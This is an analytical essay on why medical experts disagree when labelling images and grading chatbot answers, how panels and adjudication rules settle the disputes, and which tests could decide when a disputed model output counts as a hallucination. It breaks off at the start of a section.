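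Experts can disagree because they draw a boundary at different points on a continuum, as happens with retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies. Ophthalmologists decide whom to treat partly by whether the blood vessels at the back of the eye are swollen and twisted enough to count as "plus disease", with a milder degree called "preplus". When Campbell, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues, in *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, asked eight experts to classify images, agreement was low, with an average weighted kappa of only 0.30. But when the researchers ordered the images by severity, they found that each expert applied a personal cut-off fairly consistently.

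In a companion paper, Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues (2016) had six experts compare pairs of images and pick the worse one. They turned the choices into a ranking with the Elo method, which rates chess players by who beats whom. On a set of 34 images, the experts' average weighted kappa for the categories was 0.27, but their severity rankings had an average correlation of 0.84. The experts largely agreed about which eyes were worse but disagreed about how to classify them. But the rankings can't show why an expert has a low cut-off for "plus". The expert may understand the term differently from the others or be more anxious to treat.

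A finer scale could record what the experts agree on. The American Academy of Ophthalmology (2024) describes a proposed score from P1 to P9, with a reference photograph for each step, to supplement the existing categories.

Unclear definitions also seem to matter for chest X-rays. In *CheXthought* (2026), a dataset with 22,712 images read by more than one doctor, doctors agreed closely on collapsed lungs, fluid around the lung and enlarged hearts (kappa was about 0.9 for each). Agreement on other findings varied widely. *CheXthought* attributes this mainly to ambiguous labels rather than to the findings being rare.

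### Skin images that defeat both doctors and AI

Some images may not contain enough information. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five types of neural network to sort photographs of skin lesions into eight diagnoses. The photographs came from ISIC 2019, a public collection of images taken through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier for examining skin. All the networks misclassified the same 823 images. If each network's errors had been random, the networks would all have had no more than about three errors in common.

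The networks had learned from the same collection, so they might all have made mistakes that doctors wouldn't. To find out, Cino and colleagues showed six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, 190 of the difficult images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. The dermatologists did not see the official labels. The first row of the table counts only images on which they reached a majority diagnosis.

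| | Difficult images | Control images |
|---|---|---|
| Majority diagnosis matched the label | 45 of 152 (30%) | 49 of 74 (66%) |
| Agreement with the label (kappa) | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Agreement among the dermatologists (kappa) | 0.275 | 0.456 |

The doctors' majority diagnosis was wrong for all 14 of the difficult basal cell carcinomas, a common skin cancer, and they mistook 18 of the 58 melanomas for ordinary moles. So the doctors and the networks failed on the same images, though the results don't show whether they chose the same wrong diagnoses.

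Wrong labels could produce this pattern too, since everyone who diagnosed a mislabelled image correctly would be marked wrong. Cino and colleagues could trace the source of the label for 254 of the difficult images, and 245 of those labels were based on tissue examined under a microscope. Labelling errors are therefore unlikely to be the main cause, although pathologists also disagree. In their abstract, Cino and colleagues call image quality a primary driver of the failures, which seems too strong. The dermatologists complained of blur or poor quality in only 18 of the 270 images, and the paper's own conclusion is that quality only partly explains the problem.

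Agreement between a doctor and a model is therefore weak evidence that both are right. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) gives the same warning about comparisons between pathologists and software. The skin images also show that experts can disagree widely about a case that has an answer, since a biopsy had supplied the answer for most of the lesions with a traceable label.

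### Why physicians split over a chatbot's answers

A much larger set of disagreements comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical chatbots, which contains 5,000 conversations about health. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for what a good answer should or shouldn't contain, and an AI model, GPT-4.1, checks answers against them. A criterion might be that the answer should send the user to an emergency department. The physicians had worked in 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival test, objects that the physicians chose and weighted the criteria without stating the evidence behind them.

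To check the AI grader, OpenAI also had physicians judge whether answers met 34 of the more widely used criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed these 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, where each case is a combination of a conversation, an answer and a criterion.

Borgohain and Mariathas split the variance in physicians' "met" or "not met" labels by source. The physician accounted for 2.4%, so differences in how strict physicians were overall mattered little. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, because answers met some criteria much more often than others. Neither factor explained the remaining 81.8%.

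This residual includes more than disagreement. Some answers plainly met a criterion and others plainly failed it, and those differences also went into the residual because the statistical model had no term for the individual case. The published figures allow a rough estimate of their size. If two graders split on about 22% of cases, the variance between graders of the same case is half of that, or 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement about the same case makes up about 60% of it. More than 20 of the 81.8 percentage points therefore reflect differences between answers that the physicians agreed about.

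Borgohain and Mariathas found that the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the disagreement between experts. No medical specialty stood out. A program given the full text of each case did no better than guessing at predicting where experts would disagree, although earlier researchers had some success predicting which photographs of diabetic eye disease would divide them.

Missing information was the most promising explanation for disagreement. For 8,526 cases, physicians had separately recorded whether the conversation left anything uncertain and whether more information could have resolved it. Graders split on 13.2% of the cases with no uncertainty. They split on 28.0% of the cases in which the user had left out context or phrased something unclearly, so the odds of a split were 2.55 times as high in those cases. They split on 13.4% of the cases in which medicine had no settled answer,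 almost the same rate as with no uncertainty.

Medical ambiguity may still divide doctors, because the graders were judging whether an answer met a criterion, not the patient's diagnosis. Two physicians who would give different diagnoses may still agree that a chatbot should say the question is open. The result for missing context is a correlation. A better test would add the missing facts to the same conversations and have physicians grade the answers again. Even if the effect is real, these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

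Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that the limit on agreement is "largely structural". Their data can't establish this. A residual is whatever the analysis failed to explain, and better measurements might explain more of it. There is also a simpler problem, which is that 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders. Two very different situations would produce the same 22.5%:

- Every case has a clear answer, but each physician misses it 13% of the time, at random. The two will then split on 2 × 0.13 × 0.87, or about 22.6%, of cases.
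- Physicians never slip, but the profession is evenly divided on 45% of cases and unanimous on the rest. Two physicians picked at random will split on half of the divided cases, or 22.5%.

More careful grading would remove the disagreement in the first situation but none of it in the second. Two graders can only split one against one, so a single split looks the same in both situations. Twenty graders per case would usually be enough to tell them apart, because most votes would be lopsided in the first and many would be close to even in the second.

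No physician graded the same case twice either, so nobody knows how often the graders would have disagreed with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge both gaps. They suggest that such inconsistency could make up 20% to 40% of the residual, based on how often pathologists change their minds about atypia.

### Does a disputed case have a true answer?

One view is that experts disagree about a hidden fact, which later events may reveal. Pneumonia fits this view, since the patient's lungs are either infected or not, whatever the radiologists think. So do the skin lesions that a biopsy identified.

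Treatment often destroys the evidence. Chan and colleagues point out that once a patient has taken antibiotics, doctors often can't tell whether she ever had pneumonia. The researchers could therefore count missed cases but not false alarms. Likewise, once a surgeon has removed a tumour, no one can tell what it would have done if left alone.

Later events may also not settle the experts' disagreement. *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* describes ten breast biopsies on which local pathologists could not agree whether there was atypia. Doctors later removed more tissue from all ten women and found it benign, and each woman's next mammogram was normal. These results don't show that the pathologists who saw atypia were wrong, because atypia is a sign of higher risk, and a woman can have it and still have a good outcome.

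Other disputed cases may involve only a vague word and no hidden fact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. The classic example is "heap". A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. But anyone who keeps repeating that step must eventually call a single grain a heap. This is the sorites paradox. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, lists the epistemic view and supervaluationism among the most popular attempts to solve it. The same puzzle arises with a row of a thousand colitis images, each showing barely more inflammation than the one before.

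On the epistemic view, which the philosopher Timothy Williamson defends, the row has a sharp boundary, but nobody can know where it is. One image is the last mild one and the next is the first moderate one. So when the five gastroenterologists split three to two over a borderline image, one group is wrong, even though no examination could reveal which.

Supervaluationists think the meaning of "moderate" leaves several acceptable places to draw the line between it and "mild." They count a statement as true if it holds for all of these lines, false if it holds for none, and neither otherwise. For a borderline image, "the inflammation is moderate" is neither true nor false. But "the inflammation is mild or moderate" is true, because the image falls on one side or the other of every acceptable line.

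Williamson objects to replacing ordinary truth with this special kind. Ordinarily, "the inflammation is moderate" is true exactly when the inflammation is moderate. In a passage assigned in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Williamson, Vagueness*, he argues that this ordinary notion is much more plausible once the supposed advantages of the special kind prove illusory.

Both theories imply that looking harder at a borderline image won't help, but they differ on whether one of the doctors has made a mistake. *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, a chapter that argues against Williamson, defines borderline cases in a way that is easier to apply to experts. A case is borderline if two conflicting verdicts can both be free of shortcomings such as poor eyesight or faulty reasoning, and definite if at least one of them must involve such a shortcoming.

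The eye specialists' disagreement over plus disease looks like this second kind. *Vagueness*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, has a model that suits it, in which the threshold for a word like "tall" varies around an average of 180 centimetres with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. A man of 180 centimetres would then be judged tall about half the time, and a man of 185 centimetres about 84% of the time. If plus disease works in the same way, the share of experts who diagnose it indicates how severe the case is, not how many of them are right.

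A third view is that a category's purpose sets its boundary. Plus disease matters because it helps identify babies who need treatment. If trials found that treatment did more good than harm from P6 upwards, ophthalmologists could define plus disease as P6 or above. An expert who drew the line at P4 would then be wrong for a reason that anyone could check.

The dermatologist Adewole Adamson and the physician Gilbert Welch made a similar argument about early cancer in a 2019 commentary in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Healthcare IT News quotes them as saying there is "no single right answer" to what constitutes cancer. Pathologists judge how cells look at one moment, but doctors and patients care about "a tumor destined to cause symptoms". According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Physician viewpoint*, they argue that machine learning cannot solve this gold-standard problem but could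 expose it further. Adamson warns in a separate opinion piece, *AI Could Aid Cancer Diagnosis, but Caution Is Needed*, that machine learning may find more tumours that would never have harmed anyone.

In a newspaper article, Adamson and Welch propose training AI to recognise an intermediate category between cancer and not cancer. They also argue that a patient whose pathologists disagree about whether she has early cancer should be more optimistic than one whose pathologists all find the cancer obvious. That is plausible, and researchers could test it by following patients up. The intermediate category is less convincing as a way to reduce disagreement, because it replaces one boundary with two. Breast pathologists already have an intermediate category between benign tissue and DCIS, called atypia, and it is the diagnosis they agree on least.

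Defining a category by its purpose still requires facts, but these are facts about groups of patients, which trials can supply. It also means the right boundary can change with the purpose. A screening programme that only decides who should have another scan can use a lower cut-off than a surgeon deciding whether to operate, so the same image might rightly count as positive for the programme and negative for the surgeon.

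None of the three views fits every disputed case. A patient either has pneumonia or doesn't, even when experts can't tell which, but there is probably no fact about exactly where inflammation becomes moderate. Early cancer is harder to match to one view because pathologists label tissue by how it looks now, while what matters to the patient is how it will behave.

### What to believe when an equal disagrees

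Experts must still decide what to believe when they learn that a colleague disagrees. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they are equally good at judging a question and, as Kelly (2006) uses the term, have the same evidence and arguments. Suppose two such pathologists read the same slide, and one is confident it shows DCIS while the other is confident it doesn't.

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues for the equal weight view, on which two equally capable people who disagree should each give the other's conclusion as much weight as their own. Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?*, retell an example that David Christensen uses to support a similar view. Five friends at a restaurant agree to add a 20% tip to the bill and split the total evenly. Two of them, who are equally good at arithmetic, work out the shares in their heads and get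 different answers. Neither has any special reason to trust their own figure, so both should become much less confident in it.

Elga argues that rejecting the view leads to an absurd result. Suppose a pathologist assumes she is 60% likely to be right whenever she disagrees with an equally good colleague. After 100 disagreements, she would expect to have been right in about 60. She could then conclude that she is the better pathologist, even though nobody has checked any of the diagnoses.

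Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, objects that the equal weight view leaves out how well the original evidence supports each opinion. Suppose the features on the slide justify only 20% confidence in DCIS. One pathologist reads them correctly and arrives at 20%, while the other misreads them and arrives at 80%. Averaging moves both to 50%, as if the two readings were equally good. On Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, the slide still counts as evidence alongside the two opinions, so the reasonable answer may be well below 50%. This view is hard for the pathologists to apply because each believes their own reading is the correct one.

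Kelly also asks why two people should change their minds if both opinions were reasonable. If the evidence allows any confidence from, say, 65% to 70%, a doctor who is 70% confident has no obvious reason to move towards a colleague who is 65% confident. A defender of the equal weight view can avoid this objection by claiming that any body of evidence justifies exactly one level of confidence, but that is a strong claim when the evidence is as unclear as a blurred photograph.

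Other critics say the equal weight view is spineless, because it seems to require suspending judgement on nearly every controversial question. Elga raises this objection himself but denies that the view has that result. The objection is less troubling in medicine, because a doctor who is only 50% sure of a diagnosis can still order a biopsy. Weatherson notes that philosophers dispute the equal weight view itself, which is a problem for its supporters because they think disagreement among equals should lower their confidence.

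Equal weight is also hard to define exactly, as Jehle and Fitelson discuss. Of the five gastroenterologists, three answered "moderate" and two answered "mild", so counting votes gives 60% for "moderate". But if there is a right answer, the two grades are equally likely beforehand, and each doctor independently gets it right 70% of the time, the probability of "moderate" is 70%. This is because two of the "moderate" answers cancel out the two "mild" ones, leaving one doctor's opinion. Both methods treat the doctors equally, but the second also assumes that their errors are independent, which the skin images give reason to doubt.

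How much the doctors should change their minds depends on why they disagree. When the cause may be a mistake or a poor image, each has good reason to be less confident, like the friends with the restaurant bill. Doctors who have seen different notes aren't peers in the philosophers' sense, and they should exchange notes before comparing verdicts. If two ophthalmologists agree on how swollen and twisted the vessels are, and differ only over whether to call that "plus disease", neither has a reason to doubt what they saw. They need to decide how severe the changes must be before a baby should have treatment.

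## Does a panel or an adjudicator settle the matter?

Doctors who disagree about a patient can order another test or wait and see. Researchers who run a drug trial or build a test set for AI usually can't, because they need one answer for every image. So they collect several readings and combine them by a fixed rule. The rule nearly always produces an answer, but another group of equally qualified experts might have produced a different one.

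### Ways to turn several readings into one

Researchers commonly settle disagreements between readers in one of four ways. The simplest is a majority vote. In the second, they ask a third reader only when the first two differ. In the third, the readers look at the image again and discuss it openly until they agree. In the fourth, a senior arbiter sees the earlier readings and decides between them.

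Ahmad, Gottlieb and Hussain (2015), in *The 2 + 1 paradigm*, recommend a third reader for trials in ulcerative colitis. The local endoscopist who examined the patient and a central reader both score the video. The central reader is a specialist elsewhere who doesn't know which treatment the patient received. If their scores differ, a second central reader scores the video without seeing either score or knowing that the first two disagreed, and so can't just choose between their scores. Any score that two readers share becomes final, and if all three differ, the middle score becomes final.

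Small changes to the adjudication rule can change the answer. In *Alternative Endoscopy Reading Paradigms Determine Score Reliability and Effect Size*, Reinisch, Pradhan and colleagues (2023) describe a version that makes the third reader's score final, whatever the other two said. Colitis trials commonly use the Mayo endoscopic score, which is 0 (normal or inactive), 1 (mild), 2 (moderate) or 3 (severe). If the local endoscopist gives a video 2, the central reader gives it 3 and the third reader gives it 1, the final score under this version is 1.

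| Rule | Final score |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | None, since no two readers agree |
| Middle score of the three | 2 |
| Third reader's score is final | 1 |
| Senior arbiter chooses between the first two | 2 or 3 |
| Open discussion | Whatever the three can agree on |

Many trials count a score of 0 or 1 as an improvement, so this patient has improved under one of these rules but not another.

AI developers use all of these methods. Ong, Taribagil and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, examined the published evidence for 36 AI products that regulators in Europe, Australia or the United States had approved for analysing eye images. Researchers had used 167 datasets to measure the products' diagnostic accuracy. One grader had labelled the images in 17% of these datasets, two graders in 26%, and three or more in 25%. The studies didn't report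 the number of graders for the rest. When graders disagreed, different teams discussed the image, took a majority vote, repeated the grading until everyone agreed, or asked a senior clinician. Many studies described their graders only as "trained", "experienced" or "experts".

Some teams with a single grader adjudicated only the images on which the AI and the grader disagreed. This saves work, but it favours the AI. Suppose the two agree on 85 of 100 images, and an adjudicator reviews the other 15 and sides with the AI on six. The AI's measured accuracy rises from 85% to 91%. It could not have fallen, because nobody rechecked the 85 images, some of which the AI and the grader may both have got wrong.

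Adding readers helps most when their errors are independent. If three readers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. If a case is so misleading that each reader has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority's chance falls to about 35%. Voting also cannot correct a mistake that all the readers share. The difficult skin photographs were probably cases of this kind, since the dermatologists' majority diagnosis matched the official label on only 30% of them.

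### How the choice of reader changed two drug trials

The TURANDOT trial compared four doses of ontamalimab, an antibody for ulcerative colitis, with a placebo in 357 patients. Patients needed a Mayo endoscopic score of at least 2 to enter. Local endoscopists scored each patient at the start and after 12 weeks, then uploaded the videos for a central reader, who didn't know which visit a video came from.

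Before anyone learned which patients had received the drug, the trial's organisers compared some of the local and central scores. On several week-12 videos, the local endoscopist had given a 0 and the central reader a 3, the two ends of the scale. By week 12, 31.5% of patients had improved to 0 or 1 according to the local scores, but only 18.3% had according to the central scores.

The organisers then had central readers from the same pool of five score every video again. All five had received the same training, but the second scores often differed from the first. Reinisch and colleagues report disagreement on more than 40% of scores, although the agreement rates they give elsewhere imply 31% at the start of the trial and 38% at week 12. Nine patients had a qualifying score of 2 or more from the first central reader but not from the second, so they may not have been eligible for the trial.

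The intraclass correlation between the two sets of central scores rose from 0.475 at the start to 0.775 at week 12, even though the readers gave identical scores less often then. This is probably because the coefficient is lower when the cases are alike. Almost everyone entered the trial with a 2 or a 3, whereas week 12 scores ranged from 0 to 3.

The organisers kept the central score as the final score wherever the two readings matched. Where they didn't, the two readers and a third central reader discussed the video on a call until they reached a consensus. At the start of the trial, the first set of central scores had a correlation of 0.81 with this consensus and the second had 0.88, while the correlation between the two sets was 0.475. Reinisch and colleagues present the higher correlations as a benefit of consensus.

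Much of the increase is built into the method. On the 69% of starting videos where the two readers' scores matched, that score became the consensus score. Both readers also sat on the panel that settled the rest. If the panel had chosen between their two scores by coin toss, each reader would still have matched the final score on about 84% of videos.

The local endoscopists, who had examined the patients, offer a fairer comparison because they weren't on the panel. At the start of the trial, their scores correlated at 0.68 with the first set of central scores, 0.53 with the second and 0.69 with the consensus. At week 12 the figures were 0.80, 0.70 and 0.79. So the consensus had a clearly stronger correlation with the local scores than the second set did, but about the same as the first set. The local scores are an imperfect standard, though, because the endoscopists knew the patients' histories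 and may have hoped to see an improvement.

The trial's results provide better evidence for consensus. Reinisch and colleagues compared seven ways to reach a final score, and methods that used the consensus separated the two most effective doses from placebo most clearly. The central readers didn't know who had received the drug, and random scoring errors tend to hide a real difference, so a clearer difference suggests fewer errors. But this reasoning assumes that the drug works, and one of seven methods will rank first even if they are all equally good. They also made the comparison after the event, in a single trial with a single reading company. They didn't test a third reader or a senior arbiter, so the results can't show whether discussion is better than either.

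An earlier trial shows how much a result can depend on which patients the endoscopy readers admit. *The role of centralized reading of endoscopy in a randomized controlled trial* (Feagan, Sandborn and colleagues, 2013) reports on 281 patients with ulcerative colitis who received either mesalamine, an anti-inflammatory drug, or a placebo. After six weeks, 30.0% of the mesalamine group and 20.6% of the placebo group were in remission, defined largely by symptoms such as bleeding and urgency. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.069).

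A single expert then judged that 31% of the patients had never been eligible, because their bowels were less inflamed at the start than the local endoscopists had thought. Without these patients, the remission rates were 29.0% on mesalamine and 13.8% on placebo, a significant difference (P = 0.011). The mesalamine rate had barely changed, but the placebo rate had fallen by a third. If the expert excluded the same share of each group, roughly a third of the excluded patients in each group went into remission, as one would expect if many of them had mild disease that cleared up on its own.

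The expert's judgement therefore seems to have picked up something real about the patients. But the exclusion came afterwards, and the researchers' planned analysis did not show a significant benefit. Ahmad and colleagues report that in a later trial of mesalazine (another name for mesalamine), published by Kobayashi and colleagues in 2014, central reading instead narrowed the gap between drug and placebo. That trial used still images and a consensus method, whereas Feagan and colleagues relied on one reader.

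### When two panels read the same cases

A direct way to test a panel is to give its cases to a second panel. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues did this in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (2021), using 1,100 chest X-rays from five Indian hospitals. They divided nine radiologists into two groups and drew a panel of three from each group for every X-ray. The radiologists first looked for six findings independently. Each panel then had up to two rounds of anonymous written discussion online, and a majority vote settled any remaining disagreement.

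The table gives the agreement between the two sides as Krippendorff's alpha. The first column compares one radiologist from each group. In the "any reader" column, a panel reports a finding if at least one of its three members saw it.

| Finding | Single readers | Panels, majority vote | Panels, any reader | Panels, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
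| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Fluid in the lungs (at least moderate) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Majority votes were more consistent than single readers for every finding. Discussion then helped a lot with fractures and fluid, but hardly at all with the other findings. Most X-rays show none of these problems, so even an alpha of about 0.3 corresponds to agreement on more than 70% of images.

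Discussion worked well for fractures because the radiologists had mostly just overlooked them. When one panel member pointed out a broken rib, the others usually saw it too, so counting a fracture whenever any reader marked one worked just as well. Discussion also gave the panel new evidence on another X-ray, where two of the three radiologists had called the heart normal until the third measured its width against the chest's and convinced them.

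For nodules, however, agreement between the panels fell after discussion. The radiologists often disagreed about whether a faint spot was real and whether to call it a nodule, and one panel was more inclined than the other to record a "hedge" instead of "absent". Duggan and colleagues counted hedges as positive, so this difference reduced agreement.

Within the panels, 88% of disagreements ended within two rounds, but the two panels often settled on different answers. A researcher who had hired only one panel might have taken its quick agreement as a sign that the answers were right. Radiologists disagreed about whether one X-ray showed a small collapsed lung, and after discussion one panel decided that it did and the other that it didn't. One panel must have been wrong, but Duggan and colleagues couldn't say which because they had no CT scans to check the answers against. For the same reason,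 the high agreement on fractures shows only that the method is repeatable, although it would be odd if two separate panels kept reporting the same broken ribs when there were none.

Who sits on a panel matters even more when the condition is rare. In *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues (2026) asked seven specialists to look for status epilepticus, which needs urgent treatment, in EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. On an EEG, the condition means at least ten minutes of continuous seizure activity, or seizures totaling at least 12 minutes in an hour. Five of the seven specialists read all 604 recordings.

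A majority of all the reviewers found status epilepticus in eight recordings. One reviewer identified only one of these eight, while another identified all eight but also reported the condition in about 80 other recordings. Alsherbini and colleagues formed every possible panel of three from the five reviewers who had read every recording, and took a two-thirds majority as the answer. The number of positive recordings ranged from 4 to 18, depending on who was on the panel.

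They also used these answers to test an AI program. It detected 87.5% of the cases found by the majority of all reviewers, but the same program typically detected only about 71% of those found by a panel of three. With eight positive recordings, each case accounts for 12.5 percentage points, so the percentages are very uncertain. Several of the researchers work for Ceribell, the company that makes the program and the EEG device.

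On 96% of the recordings, at least 80% of the reviewers agreed about whether the patient had status epilepticus. But only two of these 582 recordings were positive. Most patients were clearly free of the condition, so the choice of panel made a big difference only for the few who might have had it.

### Can consistency stand in for truth?

Alsherbini and colleagues suggest that a stable AI program could serve as a fixed reference point, since it always gives the same reading of the same pattern. They acknowledge that this consistency would be no advantage if the program were biased towards reporting too many or too few cases. For example, a program that graded every colitis image "moderate" would be consistent but useless as a reference.

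Regulators had to weigh consistency against accuracy when they approved AIM-NASH, PathAI's tool for scoring liver biopsies in drug trials. The trials test treatments for MASH (formerly NASH), a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. Pathologists score four features: fat, inflammation in the liver's lobules, "ballooning" (swollen, damaged cells) and scarring. They often disagree, so trials commonly use two pathologists and a third to break ties.

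In its *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepted AIM-NASH as an aid to a single pathologist, who reviews its scores and accepts or rejects them. In the main tests, the ground truth came from the usual panel of two pathologists and a tiebreaker. The final test, on about 1,500 biopsies, compared pathologists who used the tool with pathologists who worked without it. In an earlier test, PathAI ran the tool alone on the same slides scanned at three sites. The first two columns of the table show weighted kappa, and the last two show percentage agreement.

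| Feature | Pathologist with the tool, against the panel | Pathologist alone, against the panel | Tool's scores at different sites | Pairs of pathologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.68 | 0.67 | 86% | 70% |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.42 | 0.30 | 85% | 45% |
| Ballooning | 0.56 | 0.41 | 91% | 56% |
| Scarring | 0.65 | 0.65 | 87% | 62% |

The tool was much more consistent than the pathologists. It brought their scores closer to the panel's for inflammation and ballooning, but made almost no difference for fat and scarring. The US FDA (2025) qualified the tool in December 2025, citing studies in which pathologists who used it agreed with an expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did.

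Because the tool and one pathologist are meant to replace the whole panel, the EMA considered agreement with the panel more important than the comparison with individual pathologists. PathAI therefore combined the individual pathologists' readings into a second panel. The second panel agreed with the first slightly better than the tool did, but the difference was within the margin PathAI had set.

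Panels are imperfect judges of these biopsies. The EMA cites a 2021 study by Sanyal and colleagues in which two panels of three experts scored 100 biopsies. The weighted kappa between the panels was 0.83 for fat and 0.71 for scarring, but only 0.51 for ballooning and 0.46 for lobular inflammation. If two expert panels agree only that well, a kappa of 0.42 between the tool and a panel may be due as much to the panel as to the tool.

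Pathologists who used the tool also agreed almost perfectly with one another. On a set of 79 biopsies, weighted kappa between pairs was above 0.9 for every feature, while pairs without the tool sometimes did no better than chance. But part of this agreement comes from the rules for using the tool. A pathologist who differs from the tool by one point is expected to accept its score, and the slide goes to a second pathologist only if the difference is two points. One-point differences occurred in 15% to 22% of cases, and two-point differences in less than 2%. So two pathologists can both sign off the tool's score when each would have chosen a different one. One point can matter, because some MASH trials count a one-stage reduction in scarring as a success.

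Consistency is still a good argument for using the tool in a trial. If it scores every biopsy one stage too high, the measured change from before to after treatment will usually be right. Two pathologists who each read one of a patient's two biopsies could report an improvement when nothing had changed. The argument fails if the drug alters the tissue in a way that misleads the tool, because the error would then differ between the treated and untreated groups.

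A steady bias also matters when trials use a score to decide who can enter. Pathologists who used AIM-NASH recognised about nine percentage points more of the patients whom the panel placed in the middle stages of scarring (2 and 3) than individual pathologists did, but they were about nine points worse at excluding everyone else. Many MASH trials recruit patients at these stages, so the tool could let in some patients whom a panel would have turned away.

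Whether consistency is enough depends on what the experts disagree about. If they disagree about where mild inflammation becomes moderate, applying the same boundary every time is most of what a panel can be expected to do. But a panel that always misses small collapsed lungs is consistent and wrong. When the EMA announced its decision, it said AIM-NASH "reliably identifies disease severity and reduces variability". The tests support the claim about variability well, but they support the claim about severity only to the extent that the panel judged severity correctly.

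### What checks the reference standard?

When endoscopists disagree about what they see, the natural next step is a biopsy. But a pathologist has to read the biopsy, and pathologists disagree too, as they did about Barrett's oesophagus. Researchers can check the pathologist against a panel, though the three breast pathologists who served as a reference panel agreed on only 75% of slides before they discussed them. A second panel can check the first, but then somebody has to decide between the panels. Each step may bring better evidence, as a biopsy does by showing things a camera can't, but every step still requires an expert's judgement.

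In practice, researchers stop consulting experts at some point and call the result the truth. In *Role of artificial intelligence in staging and assessing of treatment response*, another study of liver biopsies, the stage that one expert liver pathologist gave each validation case "was considered as truth".

The same profession often supplies both the training labels and the test answers. PathAI trained AIM-NASH's scoring on the judgements of ten liver pathologists. The software estimated how far each one tended to score high or low, then removed these tendencies from its final scores. This is a sensible way to deal with one pathologist who is stricter than the others, but it can't correct a habit that all ten share. If the pathologists on the test panel have the same habit, the test won't reveal it.

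Only evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of an image, such as what later happens to the patients, can end this chain. *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials* studied the same tool under the name AIM-MASH. Besides the usual stages, the tool can give scores on a continuous scale, and these predicted how long patients with advanced scarring lived without their disease getting worse. But showing that the tool is better than a panel would require its scores to predict the course of the disease better than the panel's do.

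The FDA has accepted a proposal to develop a non-invasive measure for MASH trials that could eventually make liver biopsies unnecessary. This is only the first step towards qualification, and the company proposing it must still agree with the agency on what data would justify relying on the measure. If the company can show that the measure predicts deaths and serious liver disease, trials could use it without asking pathologists to agree on a stage.

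## When should a disputed output count as a hallucination?

For most disputed images nobody has outside evidence such as the patient's later health, yet an evaluator still has to judge a model's answer. There are at least five tests an evaluator could use. An output would count as a hallucination if it:

- departs from the answer that most experts gave (the majority test);
- lies outside the range of answers that the experts gave (the range test);
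- reports evidence that is not in the image or the patient's record (the evidence test);
- claims more certainty or agreement than exists (the overclaiming test);
- changes arbitrarily when someone repeats the question (the repetition test).

### Five answers to one image

Suppose three gastroenterologists give an ulcerative colitis image a Mayo score of 2 (moderate) and two give it a 1 (mild). The score summarizes how the bowel lining looks. *LUX* (2026), a paper on software that captions endoscopy images, lists the findings behind the score, including a faded blood vessel pattern, redness, fragile tissue, erosions and spontaneous bleeding. Ulcers are typical of a score of 3. None of the five gastroenterologists sees an ulcer in this image, and nobody has taken a biopsy.

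A split between Mayo scores of 1 and 2 is realistic. *A comprehensive multimodal dataset and benchmark for ulcerative colitis scoring in endoscopy* (Ghatwary, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes 2,495 images that gastroenterologists scored on both the Mayo scale and the more detailed UCEIS scale, which runs from 0 to 8 and adds up points for blood vessels, bleeding, and erosions or ulcers. Of the 386 images with a UCEIS score of 2, 252 had a Mayo score of 1 and 129 had a Mayo score of 2. Images with the same UCEIS score can therefore be rated either mild or moderate on the Mayo scale.

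Now suppose five models score the disputed image, and the evaluator asks each one the same question ten times. The model that first answered "score 1" gives that answer six times and "score 2" four times. The other four repeat their first answer every time.

| Output | Majority | Range | Evidence | Overclaiming | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Score 1" | Fails | Passes | Passes | Arguable | Fails |
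| "Score 2, and any expert would agree" | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| "Score 3, deep ulcer" | Fails | Fails | Fails | Arguable | Passes |
| "Score 2, though readers may differ between 1 and 2" | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| "Score 2, confirmed by biopsy" | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The two "arguable" results depend on how the evaluator reads an answer given without any statement of certainty. If the model had to fill in a form with one number, "score 1" doesn't indicate how certain the score is. In a report to a patient, the same words could imply that the score is settled.

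Only the hedged answer passes every test. The majority and repetition tests both give a strange result. "Score 1" fails them even though two specialists gave that answer independently, and "score 2, confirmed by biopsy" passes even though nobody who knew the patient's record could honestly have given it.

### Disagreeing with the experts

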